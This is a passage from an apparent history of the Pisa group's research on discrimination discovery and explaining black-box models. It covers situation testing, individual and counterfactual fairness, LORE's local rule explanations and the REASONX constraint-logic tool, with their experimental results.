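Some researchers also object to searching every subgroup for discrimination. Liu and colleagues describe a workforce where 20% of women and 20% of men have high incomes. In one of its two sectors, 31% of women and 9% of men have high incomes, and in the other, 5% of women and 29% of men do. They prove that an acceptable gap in the whole population does not guarantee acceptable gaps in its subgroups, or the reverse. They conclude that an analyst should compare people within groups defined by attributes that explain the decision,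 such as profession, and should not judge discrimination by splitting those groups further. By this standard, the car-loan gap counts if the type of loan is a relevant distinction, which it probably is. Many of the narrower contexts in the German credit experiment would be harder to defend.

### Comparing similar people

To avoid lumping together people with different qualifications, Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, compared individuals. In situation testing, a method with an established place in discrimination law, investigators compare pairs of people who differ only in a protected trait, for instance by sending two matched testers to ask about the same flat. The Pisa version looks for matches in existing records:

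1. The program measures the distance between applicants. For a number such as income, the distance is the difference divided by the range in the data. For a category such as occupation, it is 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't. The program averages these distances over all attributes except the protected one.
2. For each member of the protected group, it finds the k most similar people inside the group and the k most similar people outside it.
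3. It subtracts the refusal rate of the outsiders from that of the insiders.
4. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it labels the person as discriminated against.

Suppose that a bank refused 12 of the 30 women most similar to one applicant, and 6 of the 30 most similar men. The difference is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Using the formula in Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is

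0.2 − 1.645 × √((0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8)/30) = 0.01

so the difference is only just distinguishable from zero.

Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in the same year, rests on the same principle of treating similar people alike. Their classifier, M, gives each person a probability of each outcome, and for every two people x and y it must satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d measures how different the two people are for the purpose of the decision, on a scale from 0 to 1, and D measures how different their probabilities are. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 50% and 70%. Giving everyone the same chance always satisfies the rule, so there is always at least one permitted classifier. The lender can use linear programming to find the one that costs it least.

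Individual fairness limits in advance how differently any two similar people can be treated, whatever groups they belong to. Situation testing checks decisions already made for differences associated with a protected trait. If a bank accepts one man and refuses another who is almost identical, it violates individual fairness, but situation testing does not flag the difference because it is not associated with a protected trait.

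Individual fairness does not guarantee statistical parity either. Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest gap in acceptance rates it allows between two groups is the "earthmover distance" between them. This is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move to make that group look like the other. If one group is much poorer and the distance measure d depends on income, a classifier can satisfy individual fairness and still refuse most of the poorer group.

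Dwork and colleagues do not appear to have drawn on the Pisa work. Their discussion of related research covers philosophy, economics, law and game theory but not data mining. They left the choice of distance measure to society, for instance to a regulator or a civil rights organisation, and admitted that justifying one was among the hardest parts of their approach. The Pisa researchers supplied a measure that works on any table, but it gives every attribute equal weight, so a trivial attribute counts as much as income.

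According to *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024), Daphne Lenders and Toon Calders later built on the Pisa distance function and tried to improve it with an algorithm that learns the weights from data. Calders had co-developed massaging in Eindhoven, so a researcher from that line of work did adopt a Pisa method.

### Association and cause

A mined rule can show that refusals are more common in a protected group, but not that membership of the group caused them. Ruggieri and colleagues explain that the right response depends on the cause. If ethnicity affects people's education, and education affects a hiring decision, then the overall gap includes a real effect of ethnicity. If a third factor, such as region, is merely correlated with both ethnicity and the decision, the analyst should compare people within each region and average the results,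 and the gap may disappear. It can be hard to tell which situation applies. The choice is especially difficult for redlining, because adjusting for neighbourhood may remove the effect that the Pisa group's theorem was meant to expose.

Situation testing has a related weakness. It compares a woman with men who have the same income, but if discrimination has lowered her income, those men are not in the same position. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann criticised such comparisons for treating a trait like sex as something that could change without affecting the rest of a person's life.

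Researchers have responded with causal models. In *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery* (2016), Zhang, Wu and Wu kept the basic procedure but used a causal network to guide the choice of similar people. Alvarez and Ruggieri first presented a method that changed the comparison in 2023 and extended it in 2025. Their program needs a set of equations describing how, for example, sex affects salary and savings. For each woman, it calculates which part of her salary and savings the equations leave unexplained, changes her sex to male, and recalculates both figures with the unexplained part held fixed. It then compares women similar to her with men similar to this counterfactual version of her.

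They tested the method on 5,000 artificial loan applications, in which they had given women lower salaries and balances, and on survey data from 21,790 law school applicants. The table shows how many people each method flagged with 15 neighbours on each side.

| People tested | Situation testing | Counterfactual version |
|---|---|---|
| Women applying for loans | 55 | 288 |
| Non-white law applicants | 33 | 256 |
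| Women applying to law school | 77 | 78 |
| Non-white women, race and sex tested separately | 5 | 8 |
| Non-white women, tested as one group | 14 | 130 |

Counterfactual situation testing found loan cases that ordinary situation testing missed. In these cases, the women in the comparison groups earned about $86,000 on average, and the bank refused 92% of them. Ordinary situation testing matched them with men on similar salaries and found no discrimination, because the bank refused 99% of those men. The counterfactual version matched them with men earning about $97,000, of whom the bank refused only 5%.

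The last two rows are relevant to a legal dispute. According to Alvarez and Ruggieri, EU law recognises discrimination on several grounds only when each ground is shown separately. Most of the 130 women would fail that test, because race made a large difference in their cases and sex made almost none. This supports the Pisa group's early decision to protect combinations of traits.

More flags don't make the method more accurate, though. The researchers wrote the decision rules for both datasets themselves, and the results depend heavily on the causal equations. The confidence intervals allow for chance differences among neighbours but not for errors in those equations. Alvarez and Ruggieri concede that testing for indirect discrimination in this way can sound like "a self-fulfilling prophecy". They treat a flag as initial evidence, and a bank could reply that it has a legitimate need to consider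 income.

The labels given to individuals can also be odd. Under counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017, a person and their counterfactual version must receive the same decision. In the loan data, the decisions on 376 women failed this test. When Alvarez and Ruggieri included each woman and her counterfactual in the groups they compared, their method flagged the same 376 women and another 44. The figures imply that the bank had accepted all 44. It had refused about a third of the women in their comparison groups and none of the men. This may point to a pattern, but it is strange to call an applicant who got the loan a victim of individual discrimination.

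### Fair on average

*Can We Trust Fair-AI?*, which Turini co-wrote, criticises the field for concentrating too much on metrics and average results. Its main example is what it calls the Yule's effect, after the statistician Udny Yule, in which a correction can remove a gap in the whole population while leaving or creating gaps within parts of it.

Ruggieri and colleagues trained a classifier on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. For each racial group, they measured how far the true positive rate was from the national average. They then set a different decision threshold for each group, which reduced the mean gap from 0.258 to 0.119, but the effects varied widely by state. In Idaho, the true positive rate for people in the "other races" category went from well below the average to well above it, while Asians in Connecticut went from favoured to disfavoured. In some states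 accuracy fell by as much as 10%.

Correcting the classifier separately for five clusters of states reduced the mean gap a little further, to 0.105. Some groups within states must be small, so chance probably explains part of the change. The national correction more than halved the mean gap. The experiment is therefore a good reason to check results in each context, as the Pisa group had done since 2008, but a weak argument against correcting classifiers at all.

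The paper's other objections are about what a metric leaves out. A dataset that records only "male" and "female" can't show how a system treats non-binary people. A system can be unfair even when each of its components is fair separately, and how a programmer fills in missing values can also affect the result. *Fair Enough?* (2023) places itself in the same critical line of research and warns that simplified recipes for fairness encourage misplaced trust.

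Ruggieri and colleagues recommended involving the people affected by a system in its design and letting a classifier pass doubtful cases to a human, rather than proposing a better metric. They also saw great potential in combining fairness research with methods that explain a model's decisions, which could help identify the reasons behind discriminatory ones.

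## How the group moved from fairness to explaining models

The Pisa group began publishing on ways to explain models in 2018, five years before *Can We Trust Fair-AI?* recommended combining such methods with fairness research. Rule mining can find a pattern in a table of decisions, but it can't show why an opaque model refused a particular applicant. In the 1970s and 1980s, for example, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program that disadvantaged women and ethnic minorities. An audit of its decisions could have revealed the gap, but would not by itself have shown that the program was inferring ethnicity from surnames and places of birth.

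Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) used this case to argue for explanation in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*. Two of their reasons follow directly from the group's fairness work. First, the prejudices that a model learns from past decisions can be hidden so deeply in it that nobody notices. Second, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information" about the logic of automated decisions that significantly affect them. They argued that without a technology for producing explanations, this right would either remain unused or outlaw many systems. Legal scholars disagree about how much explanation the regulation requires. The group also noted that one image classifier had learned to recognise wolves by the snow in the background, and that a company selling such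 a system may be liable for its mistakes.

A year later, *Meaningful Explanations of Black Box AI Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2019) described discrimination as one part of the explanation problem, where the group's earlier rules had already proved useful. The group doubted that simple rules would solve the rest, because a list of rules long enough to imitate a complex model well is too long to read. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini co-wrote these papers with Fosca Giannotti, Riccardo Guidotti and Anna Monreale.

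### Four ways to open a black box

The group began by sorting out what other researchers had done. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, divided the work into four problems:

- **Model explanation:** build a readable model, such as a decision tree, that imitates the black box on every input.
- **Outcome explanation:** give the reasons for one decision only.
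- **Inspection:** show some aspect of the model's behaviour, for instance by plotting how its predictions change as one input varies.
- **Transparent design:** train a readable model in the first place.

The first two depend on fidelity, which is how often the readable model agrees with the black box. A tree that reproduces a bad model's mistakes has high fidelity but low accuracy. None of the work the survey covered had measured how long people need to understand an explanation. Researchers usually counted rules or measured the depth of a tree instead.

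*Explaining Explanations* (2018), an overview from outside the group, summarised the survey's four-way division and called the survey "a meaningful contribution". The fourth option, using interpretable models, has strong supporters. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes with imitations that may be inaccurate. The Pisa group wanted data scientists to remain free to use any model, and put most of its effort into explaining single decisions.

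### How LORE explains one decision

The group's method is called LORE, for "local rule-based explanations". Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, assumed that a model may be very complicated overall but is usually simple in the neighbourhood of any one case. A small decision tree can then imitate it there. To explain the refusal of a loan, LORE works as follows:

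1. It makes 500 copies of the applicant and alters them with a genetic algorithm. In each of ten rounds, the algorithm keeps the best candidates, swaps attribute values between some of them and changes other values at random. A candidate scores 1 if the black box gives it the same decision as the applicant, plus 1 minus its distance from the applicant, which runs from 0 to 1. An exact copy of the applicant loses a point.
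2. It repeats the process with a score that rewards the opposite decision. A candidate who gets the loan and is 0.1 away from the applicant scores 0.9 in the first run and 1.9 in the second.
3. It trains a decision tree on the resulting 1,000 cases, each labelled with the black box's decision.
4. It follows the applicant's path through the tree, which gives the rule behind the refusal.
5. It counts how many conditions the applicant fails on each path to a loan, and keeps the paths with the fewest.

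In the paper's example, the applicant is a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800, and LORE has produced this tree:

| Age | Job | Income | Decision | Conditions the applicant fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or under | Clerk | 900 or less | Refuse | 0 |
| 25 or under | Clerk | Over 900 | Grant | 1 |
| 17 or under | Other | Any | Refuse | – |
| 18 to 25 | Other | Any | Grant | 1 |
| Over 25 | Clerk | 1,500 or less | Refuse | – |
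| Over 25 | Other | 1,500 or less | Grant | 2 |
| Over 25 | Any | Over 1,500 | Grant | 2 |

The explanation, in the first row, is that the model rejects clerks aged 25 or under who earn 900 or less. The smallest changes that would reverse the decision are an income over 900 or a different job. LORE counts these as equal, although a small raise is usually easier to get than a new job. Guidotti and colleagues also noted that some changes are impossible, such as becoming younger.

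Each path through the tree is a classification rule like the ones the group had mined since 2008. The earlier rules summarised a bank's decisions about real people, whereas LORE generates records of imaginary people and runs the model on them. One explanation takes about 10,000 runs, with two populations of 500 and ten rounds. A company can easily do this with its own model, and so can an expert with a court order, but a rejected applicant can't. Pedreschi and colleagues therefore suggested platforms where people could pool records of the decisions they had received.

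### What the 2018 tests found

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on the Adult data, the German credit data and records of more than 10,000 defendants scored by COMPAS. On each dataset they trained three kinds of black box: a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine. They mainly compared LORE with LIME, which generates random cases around the one being explained and explains the decision by giving each attribute a weight.

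The basic test was whether each method's simple model agreed with the black box on the case it was explaining. LORE did better in six of the nine combinations of dataset and model. On random forests it agreed in 90% to 94% of cases, compared with 82% to 88% for LIME. LIME's clearest lead was on the neural network trained on the Adult data, where it agreed in 99.8% of cases, compared with 91.8% for LORE. The miscoding of the German file doesn't affect these scores, because they only measure whether two models agree, but it could make the wording of an explanation wrong.

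LORE did much worse at suggesting changes. It can turn a counterfactual rule into a specific case, such as the same clerk with an income just over 900. On average, the black box's decision matched the tree's prediction for only 58.8% of these altered cases. That was still better than four simpler ways of generating neighbours, the best of which reached 50.1%. An applicant who made exactly the change LORE suggested would often have been refused again. The altered cases lie just beyond the tree's boundary, where small errors matter most, so a slightly larger raise might have worked more often.

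The claim that LORE's rules are easier to understand than LIME's weights was the researchers' own judgement. They left experiments with people for later.

### When an explanation includes race

The group continued to work on fairness after it turned to explaining models. Ruggieri co-chaired the programme of the 2020 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, and his University of Pisa page lists both fairness and explanation among his interests. In *Opening the black box*, a primer for anti-discrimination, Ruggieri, Giannotti and colleagues argued that discrimination discovery is a special case of explanation.

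Suppose LORE explains a bad credit rating with the rule that black applicants get bad credit, and its counterfactual rule is that other applicants get good credit, each with 75% confidence. Then, among people similar to the applicant, 75% of black people and 25% of others get bad credit, a risk ratio of 3. This is very close to situation testing, except that LORE generates these similar people instead of finding them in past records. If LORE's decision tree tests income first and race last, the two rules also identify a context in which the ratio applies, such as incomes of 1,500 or less.

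Such a rule is good evidence that race affects the model's decisions about people like this applicant. It doesn't show how many real people have been harmed, because the neighbours are artificial. The tree may also have split on race when the model was using something correlated with it. An auditor who can run the model can check this by changing only the applicant's race.

One example in the LORE paper explains a defendant's "high risk" score by age, a record of reoffending and being African-American. The black boxes in those experiments were models the group had trained itself, with race as an input, so a rule like this would be evidence about the group's model and not about COMPAS.

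An explanation that omits race proves much less, because the model may be using a proxy, as in redlining. In 2016, software that Amazon used to choose areas for free same-day delivery left out minority neighbourhoods. An explanation of one such decision might contain only a postcode. Pedreschi and colleagues proposed combining the postcode rule with official statistics about who lives there, as in the redlining theorem.

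### Unstable and misleading explanations

LORE generates neighbours at random, so running it twice on the same applicant can produce two different explanations. Guidotti and colleagues measured this variation by running LORE ten times on each case and comparing the attributes in the resulting rules. If one rule uses age, job and income and another uses only age and income, the overlap is two out of three, or 0.67. For neural networks and support vector machines, LORE's average overlap ranged from 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the dataset. Anchor, a rule-based successor to LIME, was less stable, with scores between 0.32 and 0.79.

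An explanation can also be stable but wrong if the model's decision boundary near the applicant is too complicated for a small tree to capture. The group replied that a good model should not have this problem, because a model with complicated boundaries around every case has probably memorised its training data instead of learning a general pattern. This argument is reasonable for good models but less reassuring for an auditor, who is often examining a model because it may be a bad one.

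Pedreschi and colleagues also conceded that purely local methods, including LORE, give no overall picture of a model. They proposed merging local explanations. A program collects a local explanation for every training case, combines the two that cover the most similar sets of people, and repeats this until only one is left. It then picks the stage of merging with the best balance between fidelity and the number of rules. In a first test on the COMPAS data, this reduced about 600 rules to about 50 with similar fidelity.

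Several later papers addressed these problems. GLocalX, which Turini co-authored in 2021, builds global explanations from local ones, and a 2024 paper by seven Pisa researchers, including Turini, described its explanations as "stable and actionable" in its title. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, also from the group, compared and benchmarked a wider range of explanation methods in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021). Outside the group, *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reviewed LORE as an example of explanation by genetic algorithm.

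### Turini's return to logic programming

Broader questions, such as why a model rejects a whole class of applicants, are hard to answer with a list of rules. In 2019 Pedreschi and colleagues suggested using meta-logic, in which a logic program reasons about other programs. Turini had published on this kind of reasoning with Pedreschi and others in 1993. He returned to it with Ruggieri and Laura State, a researcher now at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin. *Reason to explain* (2023) introduced their tool, REASONX, and *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) gives the fullest account of it.

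REASONX uses constraint logic programming, which adds a solver for equations and inequalities to logic programming. It turns each path through a decision tree into a set of inequalities, such as "income > 900". The user adds other constraints, for instance that age can't fall or that race must stay the same, and the solver finds every range of values that satisfies them all. The tree can be the model itself or one that imitates a black-box model.

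The user can also start from a partial description of an applicant. If the loan tree above were a bank's actual model, a user could ask which clerks it refuses. It would refuse clerks aged 25 or under who earn 900 or less, and clerks over 25 who earn 1,500 or less. A clerk earning 1,200 would therefore get a loan at 25 and be refused one at 26. This may be age discrimination, and LORE's explanation for the 22-year-old doesn't show it.

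REASONX can also compare two models. State and colleagues trained one tree on each half of the Adult data, to simulate a model before and after retraining. For one person, the capital gain needed to reverse the prediction rose from about 5,096 to 5,119. Someone who followed advice based on the first model could therefore fail to reverse the second model's prediction.

On the Adult data, State and colleagues compared REASONX with DiCE, a widely used program that finds similar cases with the opposite outcome. With no extra constraints, REASONX's nearest case was on average at most 0.065 away from the original, while DiCE's was at least 0.82 away. But REASONX found such a case for only 96% of people, while DiCE found one for everyone. REASONX's cases also only had to cross the boundary of a tree that imitated the black box, which may partly explain why they were so close. To check for errors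 in the imitation, REASONX can sample 10,000 cases from the region that an explanation covers and report how often the black box gives the same outcome. The sampling ignores correlations between attributes, so some of those cases may be unrealistic.

State and colleagues also used REASONX to look for bias by age, race and sex. Reversing a prediction depended more on these attributes in an ordinary decision tree than in a tree that imitated XGBoost, a more complex model. This doesn't show that XGBoost is unbiased, because a small tree that imitates it can miss a weak effect of race. The local version of the test could not have detected an effect of race or sex, because it varied only continuous attributes, such as age and capital gain, when generating neighbours, and a tree can't split on an attribute that never changes.

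The same restriction caused problems with the German credit data, for which they used the corrected file. The local trees agreed with the black box 95% of the time, but REASONX could suggest a way to reverse the decision for only 65% of applicants. In the other cases, the neighbourhood was probably too narrow to include anyone with the opposite outcome.

State and colleagues warn that the nearest change is not always the easiest to make. In *Declarative Reasoning on Explanations Using Constraint Logic Programming* (2023), they planned to test REASONX with users and real-world data. In 2026 they still listed user studies and real-world case studies as future work, so it isn't yet known whether loan officers or applicants would find REASONX's answers useful.
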